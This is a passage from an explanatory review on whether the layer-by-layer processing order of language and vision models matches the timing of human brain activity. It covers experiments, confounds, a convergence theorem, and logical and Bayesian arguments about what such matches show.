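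Goldstein and colleagues tested this by building artificial networks that do nothing but fade. They took the representations at the first and last layers and blended them in different proportions:

$$\tilde{h}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h_1 + \alpha\,h_{48}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, the blend is three quarters first layer and one quarter last layer. The researchers made about a thousand blends, drew 46 at random, sorted them by $\alpha$ and placed them between the real first and last layers. They ran the timing analysis on this stack of 48 and repeated the procedure with 10,000 random draws. The real network's layer-time correlation was significantly higher than those of the artificial stacks ($p < 0.01$).

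This is a good control because the artificial stacks have the same endpoints as GPT-2 XL and a perfectly regular order in between. It rules out a straight-line fade between those endpoints as the whole explanation, so the transformations in the middle layers must contribute something to the match in timing. We still don't know what they contribute, because a network could move from the previous word to the next along a curved path unrelated to the brain's intermediate steps. A later section covers the statistics of such gradual drift.

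Goldstein and colleagues conclude that they have found evidence of "shared computational principles", and in places they write more strongly of shared internal computations. They are also frank about the differences. Transformers are designed to handle many words in parallel, while the brain largely takes them one at a time. The sequence they found unfolds over time within a single brain area, which leads them to suggest that a recurrent network, one that feeds its output back into itself, may be a better model of the brain than a stack of separate layers. They add that a layer's function can change with the input, and that peaks before the start of a word could reflect either prediction or leftover information about earlier words. (They also tested a sequence of linguistic stages against the same recordings, with results that bear on whether people have one order to match.)

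### Three listeners and 22 models

Raugel and colleagues tested how general the pattern is by comparing 22 models with MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Their abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings gives the number of models as 17, probably because it counts only those in the main comparisons, which are nine well-known models and eight sizes of a model called Pythia. The other five, three bidirectional models and two very large ones, appear only in supplementary analyses.

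The researchers took nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10% and 90% of its depth. They gave the models 50 words of context in most analyses and concentrated on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. When they averaged the peak times across the nine main models, which smooths out the irregularities of individual models, the layer-time correlation was 0.99. GPT-2 XL had the lowest individual correlation of the nine, at 0.85.

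Two of the nine models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are not standard transformers. They carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, which is presumably closer to how the brain works. Both showed the order, but untrained versions of the models did not, and they predicted brain activity very poorly. These results matched the predictions about different designs and untrained networks, although all nine models learned to predict the next word and process text through a stack of layers.

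The researchers then varied one factor at a time:

| Factor | Model | Layer-time correlation at each extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Pythia | 0.44 (14 million parameters), 0.96 (12 billion) |
| Amount of context | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 (one word), 0.93 (1,000 words) |
| Predictability of the word | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 (most surprising quarter), 0.92 (most expected quarter) |

The Pythia models share their training data and training procedure, so better data does not explain the rise with size. The rise levels off, but only in larger models, where a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion. The low scores are also imprecise. A correlation across only nine layers has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a score of 0.44 does not rule out some order in the smallest Pythia.

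The effect of context is stronger evidence, because the network and its weights stay the same and only the amount of text it receives changes. The order therefore cannot be a fixed property of the stack of layers. It seems to depend on how the deeper layers use earlier words, which is the kind of processing a theory of language comprehension should explain.

Predictability did not significantly affect the timing. Raugel and colleagues infer that the order does not arise simply because models and brains both guess the next word correctly. Their result for surprising words is more encouraging for the convergence view than that of Goldstein and colleagues, who found that the order disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus. But MEG mixes activity from many areas, so a loss of order in one area could easily go unnoticed.

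If solving the problem of language pushes a model towards the human processing order, models that predict words better should have higher layer-time correlations. Raugel and colleagues found this when they gave one model more context, but not when they compared Pythia models of different sizes. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether size and context affect the order directly or through something else that changes with them.

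Bidirectional models, which use the words both before and after a given word, are the clearest exception to the pattern. BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa and the speech model wav2vec 2.0 had brain scores comparable to those of the other models, but their layer-time correlations were much lower and not significant. BERT is also the network in which Tenney and colleagues found grammar before meaning. A model can therefore roughly follow a sequence of linguistic stages and predict brain activity well without matching the brain's timing. Raugel and colleagues point out that listeners, like the next-word predictors, can't use words that come later. If that explains the difference, the matching order depends at least partly on how information reaches the model.

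Raugel and colleagues conclude from these results that brains and language models "don't just share similar representations, but a similar computational path too". The NeurIPS abstract more cautiously reports new evidence for "a partial convergence", which is easier to defend. A computational path consists of steps that each lead to the next, but the regressions show only when information resembling each layer is available in the brain. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction about brain scores, which could reflect shared computation or merely overlapping statistical and semantic structure in what the two systems represent.

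Raugel and colleagues list three limitations of their study. MEG has poor spatial resolution and largely misses activity deep in the brain. Three listeners are too few to show how the order varies between people, although each showed a similar pattern. And the main models take text as input, while people receive language through their senses. The researchers also acknowledge that models and brains may represent syntactic structure and semantic roles in fundamentally different ways, which is a large concession for anyone who hopes to identify the shared steps.

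### The same measure in vision

If convergence is a general tendency of learning systems, it should also appear outside language. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. It compared the network with MEG recordings of four people looking at photographs and found a layer-time correlation of 0.96.

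They saved the network throughout its training, so they could also follow how the order developed. Before training, the correlation was negative: the deepest layers best matched the earliest brain responses. It reached half its final value after about 0.7% of training, while the brain score took about 2%. The negative starting point is good evidence that stacking layers does not produce a human-like order by itself, at least in this type of network. The early rise is harder to reconcile with the convergence view, because the network is still far from a good solution at that point. Some of the order seems to require only the first and easiest things a network learns.

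The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on satellite or microscope images became more brain-like, but less so than a network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. Raugel and colleagues caution that all the networks in this vision study belong to one family, which is "hierarchical by design", and that other architectures and training methods might behave differently.

### A mathematical case for convergence

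These experiments show a match but do not explain it. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers an explanation in several theorems. The underlying idea, which Yamins had earlier developed with the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two networks that solve the same hard task are likely to resemble each other inside.

Suppose that networks $A$ and $B$ solve the same task and that a linear map turns the activity of $A$'s last layer into that of $B$'s. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, such a map also exists for the layer before, and so on back through the network. They call this "zippering". Roughly, if the two networks differed at an early layer in a way no linear map could undo, each later non-linear step would amplify the difference until the networks could no longer give the same output. Because the layers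 match one by one, the two networks must also go through their representations in the same order.

One condition is that the networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units. Another is that training does not lead networks to the rare exceptions in which the theorem fails. Yamins and Nayebi say that both need testing. They speculate that brains are close to minimal because unnecessary neurons use energy. If the conditions hold, they consider convergence between networks and brains mathematically inevitable for sufficiently hard tasks.

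Real networks never match exactly, so they also prove an approximate version. Let $e_\ell$ be the mismatch at layer $\ell$, meaning the error that remains when a linear map predicts $B$'s activity there from $A$'s. The mismatch at the next layer sets a limit on it:

$$e_\ell \le L_\ell \, e_{\ell+1}.$$

The theorem's usefulness depends on the constant $L_\ell$, which Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any standard architecture. If it were 1.5 at every layer, a small mismatch at the end could be up to 58 times as large ten layers earlier ($1.5^{10} \approx 58$), and the theorem would guarantee very little about the early layers. The guarantee for those layers would be strong if the constant were close to 1.

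For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi show that linear matches carry backwards through the running representation that each layer adds to. The theorem applies to the layer-time studies because they take their data from that representation and their encoding models use linear maps. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at the same relative depth had similar representations. This is good evidence that language models share an order with one another.

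Extending the result to brains is harder. The theorem concerns two systems that solve the same task, and people do much more with language than predict the next word. It also concerns successive layers, while Goldstein and colleagues found their sequence at successive moments within single brain areas. Finally, the argument starts from a close match at the last layer and works backwards. In the language studies, the middle layers match the brain best and the last layers do worse, so the theorem can still be true but its starting condition is not met.

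Some evidence also suggests that good models differ more than the theory might lead one to expect. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings and found that several very different ones predicted a given brain region about equally well. They then checked whether a model's layer had the same pattern of similarity to all the other visual regions as the brain region did. These patterns were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models can therefore match a brain region equally well without being equally brain-like, and Höfling and colleagues argue that claims about shared computation may need stronger evidence than such a match. The results do not refute a theorem about solutions to the same task, because many of the 47 models had learned different tasks.

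## The view that the match comes from the input, the task or the architecture

A model and a person could process language in the same order without having similar mechanisms. Words reach both in sequence, the task may require some steps before others, and a network's layers can only run from first to last. Researchers who favour these explanations can accept that the match exists while arguing that very different systems would also show it.

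### Counting the possible orders

Suppose a task has four steps, A, B, C and D, and each needs the result of the one before. Every system that does the task correctly must follow that order, so if a person and a network both follow it, we learn only that both can do the task.

Now suppose that the steps form two independent pairs. A listener must recognise a word (A) before choosing between its meanings (B), and must hear the pitch of a voice (C) before using it to judge the speaker's mood (D). There are six possible orders: ABCD, ACBD, ACDB, CABD, CADB and CDAB. If no step depended on any other, there would be $4! = 24$ orders.

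The number of possible orders limits how much a match can tell us. Let $N$ be that number, and suppose that two systems with unrelated mechanisms are equally likely to follow any of the orders. They then agree with probability $1/N$. If two systems with the same mechanism always agree, the likelihood ratio in favour of a shared mechanism is

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unrelated mechanisms})} = \frac{1}{1/N} = N.$$

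The ratio is 1 for the chain, 6 for the two pairs and 24 for the unconstrained steps. It will usually be lower in practice, because some orders are easier than others. If unrelated systems follow one of the six orders half the time and each of the other five a tenth of the time, they agree with probability $0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.30$, and the ratio drops from 6 to about 3.3.

Likewise, correctly predicting the order of five stages supports a theory by the full ratio of 120 only if no stage depends on the result of another.

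In some matches between models and people, each step largely depends on the one before, so the order is almost inevitable. In the sequence that Caucheteux and King found, for example, people saw a printed word before they recognised it. The order of grammar and meaning is less constrained, and BERT reversed part of its usual order on the baseball sentence that Tenney and colleagues examined. If people also reversed that part of the order on that sentence, the match would be much more informative than a match on the average order.

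Someone who believes in convergence can accept all of this. Yamins and Nayebi also explain the match by the demands of the task, but they argue that a hard enough task determines the content of each stage as well as the order. But a task can determine the order without determining the content. For example, two programs that find the median of a list might both sort the list and then pick the middle number. If one sorts by merging short lists and the other by repeatedly splitting a long one, their steps come in the same order, but studying the second program wouldn't reveal how the first one sorts.

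### Words that carry information about their neighbours

In ordinary speech, neighbouring words are related. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so a regression given the word "Holmes" can partly reconstruct the brain's response to "Sherlock", which the listener heard a moment earlier. The brain can then appear to have represented "Holmes" before the listener heard it.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested whether dependencies in the stimulus could account for an influential 2022 result. Goldstein's group had reported that a word's representation predicted brain activity up to two seconds before the word began, and that the effect was stronger for predictable words. The group took both findings as signs that the brain predicts upcoming words.

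Schönmann and colleagues first reproduced both signs in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Even random vectors could predict the brain activity that preceded a word. These vectors gave each word 300 arbitrary numbers, so they contained no information except which word it was.

They then ran the same analysis on two things that cannot predict anything. In one test, they replaced the brain recordings with the vectors of the words the listener was hearing at each moment. In the other, they used the loudness of the speech and its energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs of "prediction" appeared in both tests, and they also appeared when the researchers used the podcast from the 2022 study.

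In another MEG dataset, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both their brain activity and the sound. Schönmann and colleagues had far less data per person here, which could explain the missing effect in the brain, but they consider the artificial speech a more convincing explanation.

Goldstein's group had anticipated part of the problem and tried to remove what neighbouring words' representations had in common. Schönmann and colleagues used a general version of this correction:

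$$\tilde{x}_w = x_w - A\,x_{w-1}.$$

Here $x_w$ is the vector for word $w$, and $A$ is the matrix that best predicts each word's vector linearly from the previous one. The corrected vector $\tilde{x}_w$ no longer predicted the vectors of earlier words, but it still predicted the earlier sound. The corrected vector still identifies its word, and the recording still contains the preceding words, so the regression can relearn which sounds tend to precede which words. The same applies to brain recordings, because the listener's brain responds to those sounds.

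A reviewer pointed out that real prediction might still contribute to the effect. Schönmann and colleagues replied that they were testing what counts as evidence for prediction, not whether the brain predicts. They propose that activity before a word should count as evidence only if it is more predictable than a passive signal such as the sound. Their MEG data did not meet this standard, although they think less noisy recordings from electrodes on the cortex might.

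Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, partly disagree. They analysed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings, along with the electrode recordings behind the 2022 result. They removed from each word's vector whatever it shared with the previous eight words, or about two seconds of speech. Brain activity before the word remained almost as predictable, and they concluded that similarity between neighbouring vectors was not the cause. They accept that their corrections leave some regularities of natural speech, such as links between words further apart.

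The two groups agree that the effect is poor evidence of prediction. If the brain activated "Holmes" in advance, its activity before the word should resemble its activity afterwards. Azizpour and colleagues fitted their regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the match was strongest, and tested it on earlier activity, where it worked for at most the last 400 milliseconds before the word. They then removed from the earlier activity everything it shared with the later activity, which should remove any advance activation of the word. The resemblance disappeared, but a regression fitted directly to the earlier activity still worked almost as well, so most of the effect must have another source.

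They also added the vectors of neighbouring words to the regression. The next word's vector helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the listener was usually already hearing the next word. The previous word's vector helped immediately, which suggests that the brain was still processing what it had already heard. These tests do not rule out prediction. The brain's representation of a word kept changing after the word began, so a prediction could take a form that a regression fitted to later activity would miss.

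### Layers that peak before the word

The layer-time study by Goldstein and colleagues has the same problem, because the match between the first layer of GPT-2 XL and activity in the temporal pole peaked before the word began.

A rough calculation suggests that the sequence of words could explain much of this. Words in the podcast began about 360 milliseconds apart on average. If the brain's response to every word peaked after 300 milliseconds, the response to the previous word would peak 60 milliseconds before the current word began, and the response to the current word 300 milliseconds after. The observed peaks for the first and last layers were not far from these times, at about 100 milliseconds before and 400 milliseconds after. The first layer mostly carries information about the previous word, so its early peak could simply be the response to that word.

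The layers in between are harder to explain this way. Goldstein and colleagues built artificial layers by blending the first and last layers, and these matched the brain's timing less well than the real ones. The order also held in the inferior frontal gyrus for words that were not among GPT-2 XL's top five guesses, for which the late layers often represented the wrong word. And the order was much weaker when Raugel and colleagues gave a model only one word of context, although the listeners had heard the same sequence of words. That sequence probably explains part of the match, especially at the two ends of the network, but it does not explain all of it.

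### Slow drift and word position

Brain recordings have other regularities that a regression can pick up. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers choose test sentences at random, most will have close neighbours among the sentences used to fit the regression. A model can then score well just by encoding which sentences belong to the same passage.

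Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how badly this had distorted earlier results. They reanalysed three datasets from a well-known 2021 comparison of 43 models. For the main fMRI dataset, where people read short passages, they built a control that represented only which sentences were close together in time and contained no language. When the test sentences were chosen at random, this control predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL.

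The choice of test sentences also changed which layers looked most brain-like. With random sentences held out for testing, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored best and the middle layers worst. With whole passages held out instead, the middle layers scored best. The two sets of layer scores had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so a claim about the best layer could have been nearly the opposite of the truth.

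Feghhi and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2 XL on the same fMRI dataset. The length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of what the model could predict. The model carries this information even without training because it adds a vector for each position to its input. Words in the same position therefore start out similar, and adding up the representations of all the words in a sentence reveals how many there are. An untrained network's brain score is therefore weak evidence that the transformer design itself is brain-like.

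Word position also had a large effect in recordings from electrodes on the cortex, made while five people read 52 eight-word sentences. A few numbers describing each word's place in its sentence predicted brain activity 91% as well as the trained GPT-2 XL did, and accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained.

These results weaken early brain scores more than they weaken the layer-time studies. In the electrode data, the layer scores were fairly similar for both ways of choosing test sentences (correlation 0.62). Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse any dataset with many hours of recordings per person, like the one Raugel and colleagues used. Word position could also raise the scores of many layers without making the deeper ones peak later.

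### Vision networks before and after training

If a stack of layers were enough to produce a human-like order, an untrained network should show it. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues tested this for vision in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016). They recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at 118 photographs of objects and compared it with five versions of an eight-layer network.

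The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which needs no regression. For each of the 6,903 pairs of photographs, they measured how much the brain's responses to the two photographs differed and how much a given layer's responses differed. If the same pairs differ most in both, the layer matches the brain. They repeated the comparison for every millisecond of the MEG recording, found the time at which each layer matched best, and correlated that time with the layer's depth.

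| What the network learned from | Layer-time correlation |
|---|---|
| Photographs labelled by object | 0.35 |
| Photographs labelled by scene | 0.44 |
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.6 |
| Photographs with random labels | −0.01 |
| Noise images | −0.04 |

The untrained network had the strongest relation of the five, but it was reversed, with deeper layers matching earlier brain activity. This is strong evidence that architecture alone does not explain the match. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues later found the same reversal in DINOv3 before training. Untrained language models also lacked the human-like order, but they did not show the same reversal.

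Training alone was not enough either. Networks trained on random labels or noise had no significant order, so a network needs real patterns to learn. It apparently does not need labels, since DINOv3 developed the order without them.

The networks that learned objects did not differ significantly from those that learned scenes, so the order does not seem to depend on the exact task. This fits the view that any system that learns to make sense of photographs has to go through similar steps. The convergence view predicts the same result for the same reason. The two views differ on whether the steps themselves are alike, and the table does not contain the evidence to decide that.

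The match was also less complete than a single correlation suggests. In the network that learned objects, the first four layers had a weak negative relation with time, and only the last four showed a clear human-like order. Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, found a similarly partial match with EEG recordings of people looking at scenes. Early layers best explained the first 200 milliseconds of activity at every electrode. They also best explained later activity at most electrodes, and late layers did so only at electrodes over the right side of the back of the head.

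Architecture probably still contributes to the order, though it does not produce it by itself. Every network in these studies has a stack of layers, so the results cannot show what would happen without one. Bidirectional language models had no significant layer-time correlation in the study by Raugel and colleagues, which suggests that a network's design affects whether training produces the order.

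### A disputed advantage for untrained networks

Cichy and colleagues also compared their networks with fMRI recordings. The untrained network matched the brain better than the one trained to recognize objects in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive most visual information, but worse in higher visual areas. This raised the possibility that the early part of the match comes from architecture and only the later part from learning.

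*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) seemed to support this view. Leutenegger compared a small untrained network with versions trained by four different learning rules, using fMRI recordings of three people who looked at 720 images of objects. In V1, the untrained network's match was 0.053, compared with 0.022 for a network trained in the standard way. But in an area that responds to objects, the trained network did better.

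However, the trained network had learned from 32-by-32-pixel images, while the comparison used 224-by-224-pixel images. Leutenegger's *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) tested six image sizes. At 32 pixels, the two networks matched V1 equally well. The gap grew steadily with image size, mostly because the trained network's match got worse.

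The resolution was only part of the problem. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger traced the advantage to the way he had prepared the brain data. Some points in V1 respond more strongly than others to almost any image. If this common pattern stays in the data, the responses to two images look similar mainly when both are strong, and their strength depends largely on contrast. The untrained network's similarities depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did, which made it look more like V1. Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005.

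Of 28 ways of analysing the same data, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 showed no clear difference. With an encoding model, the trained network came out ahead at every setting, and again in all eight people in another dataset. Leutenegger has since added notes to both earlier papers saying their main results are not robust.

A simple baseline that used only the brightness and contrast of different parts of the image predicted V1 better than any of the networks did, so the reversal does not mean that training made the network see like a person. Brightness and contrast are properties of the input, and any system that processes an image has access to them from the start. An early layer could therefore match early brain activity without sharing any computation with it. These comparisons measured how well the networks matched a brain region,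 not the order of processing, but they show that the first step of a matching order may reflect little more than the input.

### Three languages and no progression across regions

The architecture of neural networks has also led researchers to compare their layers to regions of the brain. Yang and colleagues tested this analogy with brain recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers. Their main model was a 12-layer multilingual BERT. They fitted their encoding models on eight sections of the story and tested them on the ninth, which avoids the problem with randomly chosen test data.

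For most pairs of layers, the scores did not differ significantly in most of the 416 regions. When the researchers identified the best layer for each region, early layers did best near the auditory cortex in Mandarin speakers, as the analogy predicts. But they did best in frontal regions in English speakers, and in regions at the back of the brain, which mainly handle vision, in French speakers. Unstable data do not easily explain these differences, because about nine out of ten regions kept the same best layer when the researchers resampled the participants within a language.

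The scores stayed flat even though BERT's representations changed considerably from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the regressions rely on information that remains in every layer, particularly the meanings of individual words. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT's last layer in all three languages.

FastText and BERT also differ in their training and vocabulary, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of context. A fairer test compares BERT's last layer with its own input vectors. The last layer explained something extra in 46 regions of the English speakers' brains, and the input vectors did so in none. Context therefore adds information, but the 46 regions did not form the expected hierarchy.

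The most obvious reply is that fMRI is too slow to show the order of steps within a word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that studies with faster recordings have found orderly effects. Their own study also averaged the signal over each region, which could hide smaller areas that prefer a particular layer. The scores were also low, with an average correlation of only 0.038 even in the best-predicted network of regions, which leaves little room for differences between layers to show up.

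Another reply is that the deeper layers may have had too little context. The models received only the current sentence, 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard the whole story up to that point. Yang and colleagues chose this window partly because some earlier studies had found that models match the brain better with short contexts. But in the study by Raugel and colleagues, the layer-time correlation rose steeply with the amount of context.

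The use of BERT is a smaller concern. Models of this kind lacked a significant layer-time correlation, but Yang and colleagues repeated the layer comparison in English with GPT-2 and Mistral, which use only current and earlier words. GPT-2's layers again differed little. Mistral's differed more, but only in some regions, and neither model showed a steady progression from sensory to higher regions. Repeating the analysis with several hundred words of context would show whether the short window was responsible.

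## The view that the inference is invalid, and the reply that it is weak evidence

A match in order could come from the input, the task or the architecture rather than from shared computation, and better data can help to separate these explanations. But Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that much of the research comparing networks with brains relies on reasoning that would be invalid however good the data were. They object to any inference from a correlation with human data to a claim about how a model works, including inferences from layer-time correlations.

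### The argument written out

Guest and Martin reconstruct a line of reasoning that they find in many papers:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
2. The model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, the model does what humans do.

This looks like modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P, then Q" and P. Modus ponens is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The weak premise is the conditional in the first line.

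Guest and Martin test whether researchers believe that conditional by applying modus tollens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and not-Q together imply not-P. Their example is adversarial images. An engineer changes a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, but the network labels it a gibbon. The network is not doing what humans do, so if the conditional were true, the network could not correlate with human data. Yet researchers have measured that correlation. They usually respond that the network needs different training or a different design, and some suggest that the error is human-like after all. Nobody concludes that the correlation never existed, so nobody seems to hold the conditional in the form that modus ponens requires.

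BERT provides a similar case for processing order. It has a good brain score but no significant layer-time correlation, so a good brain score does not imply that a model processes language as people do.

Researchers can defend the reverse conditional, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. But the argument then has the form "if Q, then P; P; therefore Q", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Applied to processing order, the argument is that if a model computes as people do, its layers will match the brain's timing; they match; therefore it computes as people do. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, for instance if the match came from the sequence of words.

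Whether researchers argue this way is less clear. Guest and Martin rely mostly on short quotations, and they acknowledge that a word like "may" makes a claim probabilistic. They quote the same 2021 preprint from Goldstein's group twice, once for calling networks "biologically feasible" and once for cautioning that networks may simply memorise and interpolate. The layer-time papers are also mixed. Goldstein and colleagues mostly write of evidence for shared principles, which is compatible with an inductive argument. Raugel and colleagues come closer to the fallacy when they state that models and brains follow a similar computational path.

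### Two ways to sort a list

The fallacy matters in practice because different mechanisms can produce the same result, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin's example is two clocks that look identical from the outside and both show the time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. Nobody could learn from the chip that the clockwork one needs winding.

Someone might reply that the layer-time studies look behind the clock face, at what happens between input and output. This does help, but different mechanisms can also share intermediate steps. Selection sort, a simple way to put numbers in order, repeatedly finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it into the next position. Insertion sort takes the next number along and slides it into place among those it has already handled. Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, they proceed as follows:

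| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 1 3 2 | 4 1 3 2 |
| After step 1 | 1 4 3 2 | 1 4 3 2 |
| After step 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 3 4 2 |
| After step 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

The two methods give the same answer and agree after step 1, but they differ after step 2. Had the list been 2, 1, 3, 4, they would have agreed at every step. An experimenter who used only lists like that would find a perfect match between two different mechanisms. Looking inside a system rules out some mechanisms, but how many depends on the inputs.

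A match in the order of stages is even weaker evidence. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that a deep neural network (DNN) could capture the sequence of the visual system's processing stages without representing the processing at each one. They would still count this as part of an explanation, since scientific models rarely explain everything about a system.

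Whether two systems share a mechanism also depends on the level of description. Each clock contains a part that oscillates at a steady rate and a part that counts the oscillations, so at that level the clocks do share a mechanism. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) propose a standard for choosing the level. The description should be abstract, but detailed enough to run as a program, and researchers should map the model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one person's brain onto another's. This standard is reasonable, since no two brains match neuron for neuron. Two researchers can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a computation is shared, because one of them has a more abstract description in mind.

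### How much a match adds

The obvious reply to Guest and Martin is that science rarely works by deduction. A successful prediction makes a hypothesis more probable without proving it, and almost every inference from a successful prediction to a hypothesis affirms the consequent. They don't deny this. In a footnote, they explain that they took the deductive form from the literature and do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. They also accept that correlations can support a model when researchers start from a hypothesis about the mechanism.

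They do insist that an inductive argument needs support from facts about its subject, an idea they take from the philosopher John Norton. One sample of a chemical element is enough to establish the melting point of every sample because elements are uniform, but one piece of wax is not enough to do this for all wax, because waxes are mixtures. A network and a brain might resemble two samples of an element or two pieces of wax, and we can't tell which from the form of the argument.

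Neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about brain scans. They often infer from activity in a brain region that a person is engaged in a particular mental process, which is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, agreed that this is not deductively valid but argued that it still provides some information. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience*, describe how he estimated how much, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, favoured the involvement of language by a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Poldrack called this a positive but relatively weak increase in confidence.

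The same method works for processing order. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a model and people share a computation, $R$ the rival that the order comes from the input, the task or the architecture, and $M$ a match in order. If $S$ and $R$ are the only possibilities, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid R)\,P(R)}.$$

Suppose that shared computation has a probability of 0.2 before anyone measures the order, and that it would produce a match 90% of the time, with noisy recordings hiding the rest. If the task allows only one order, the rival predicts the match just as well:

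$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.90} = 0.20.$$

The match has changed nothing. If the rival would produce a match only 1 time in 6, the result is

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.8/6} = \frac{0.18}{0.313} \approx 0.57,$$

and if it would do so 1 time in 24,

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.8/24} = \frac{0.18}{0.213} \approx 0.84.$$

The table adds what would happen if the orders failed to match:

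| Chance of a match under the rival | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 6 | 5.4 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 24 | 21.6 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

All the inputs are assumptions. The prior of 0.2 reflects moderate scepticism, and nobody has measured the 0.9 chance of a match if the hypothesis is true. The chances of 1 in 6 and 1 in 24 come from counting the possible orders and treating them as equally likely. If unrelated systems tend to favour one of the six orders, so that they agree 30% of the time, the probability after a match is only 0.43.

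Uncertainty about the rival explanation makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a researcher thinks the task is equally likely to permit one order or 24. The probability of a match under the rival explanation is then the average of 0.9 and 1/24, or about 0.47, and the probability of shared computation rises only to 0.32. One plausible explanation that predicts the match well is enough to remove most of the match's value as evidence, even if every other explanation predicts it badly.

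The last column is the inductive counterpart of modus tollens. If a match raises the probability of shared computation, a mismatch must lower it. Researchers who take the order in GPT-2 XL as evidence that it computes as people do should therefore take the missing order in BERT as evidence that BERT does not.

Testing more models may add little evidence. Two independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.4, would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.88. But the nine main models in the study by Raugel and colleagues share a training task and a layered design. If one of them matches the brain's order for those reasons, the others probably will too, whether or not any of them shares a computation with people.

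### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Elber-Dorozko, in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, agrees that inferences from brain data are not deductive but rejects the Bayesian account of them. Scientists know too little about how brains carry out cognitive processes to say how probable a recording would be under a given model, so the likelihoods are at best rough guesses. Elber-Dorozko prefers inference to the best explanation, in which scientists accept the hypothesis that would best explain what they found.

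The paper's main example is how animals track the direction they are facing. Theorists had proposed a model in which the possible directions form an abstract ring. In fruit flies, researchers then found an actual ring of tissue in which a single spot of activity moves around as the fly turns. In mice, the neurons involved are not arranged in any such order, and a ring appears only after researchers statistically compress the activity of the whole population. Elber-Dorozko considers the evidence from flies much more convincing, because it is hard to see how such a structure could have arisen unless evolution had shaped it to represent direction.

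This example arguably supports using likelihoods. The fly's ring is convincing because it would be very improbable if the tissue had some other function, and one can judge that without an exact figure. By the same standard, a layer-time correlation looks more like the mouse's ring, because it comes from thousands of regressions and several processes unrelated to shared computation could produce it.

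Elber-Dorozko also objects that Bayesian reasoning requires a failure to find the expected activity to count against the model, even though such a failure is often uninformative because researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The failure does have to count, but it may count very little. Suppose a test produces a match 10% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 0.1% of the time if it is false. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2, a match raises it to 0.96, while a failure lowers it only to 0.18.

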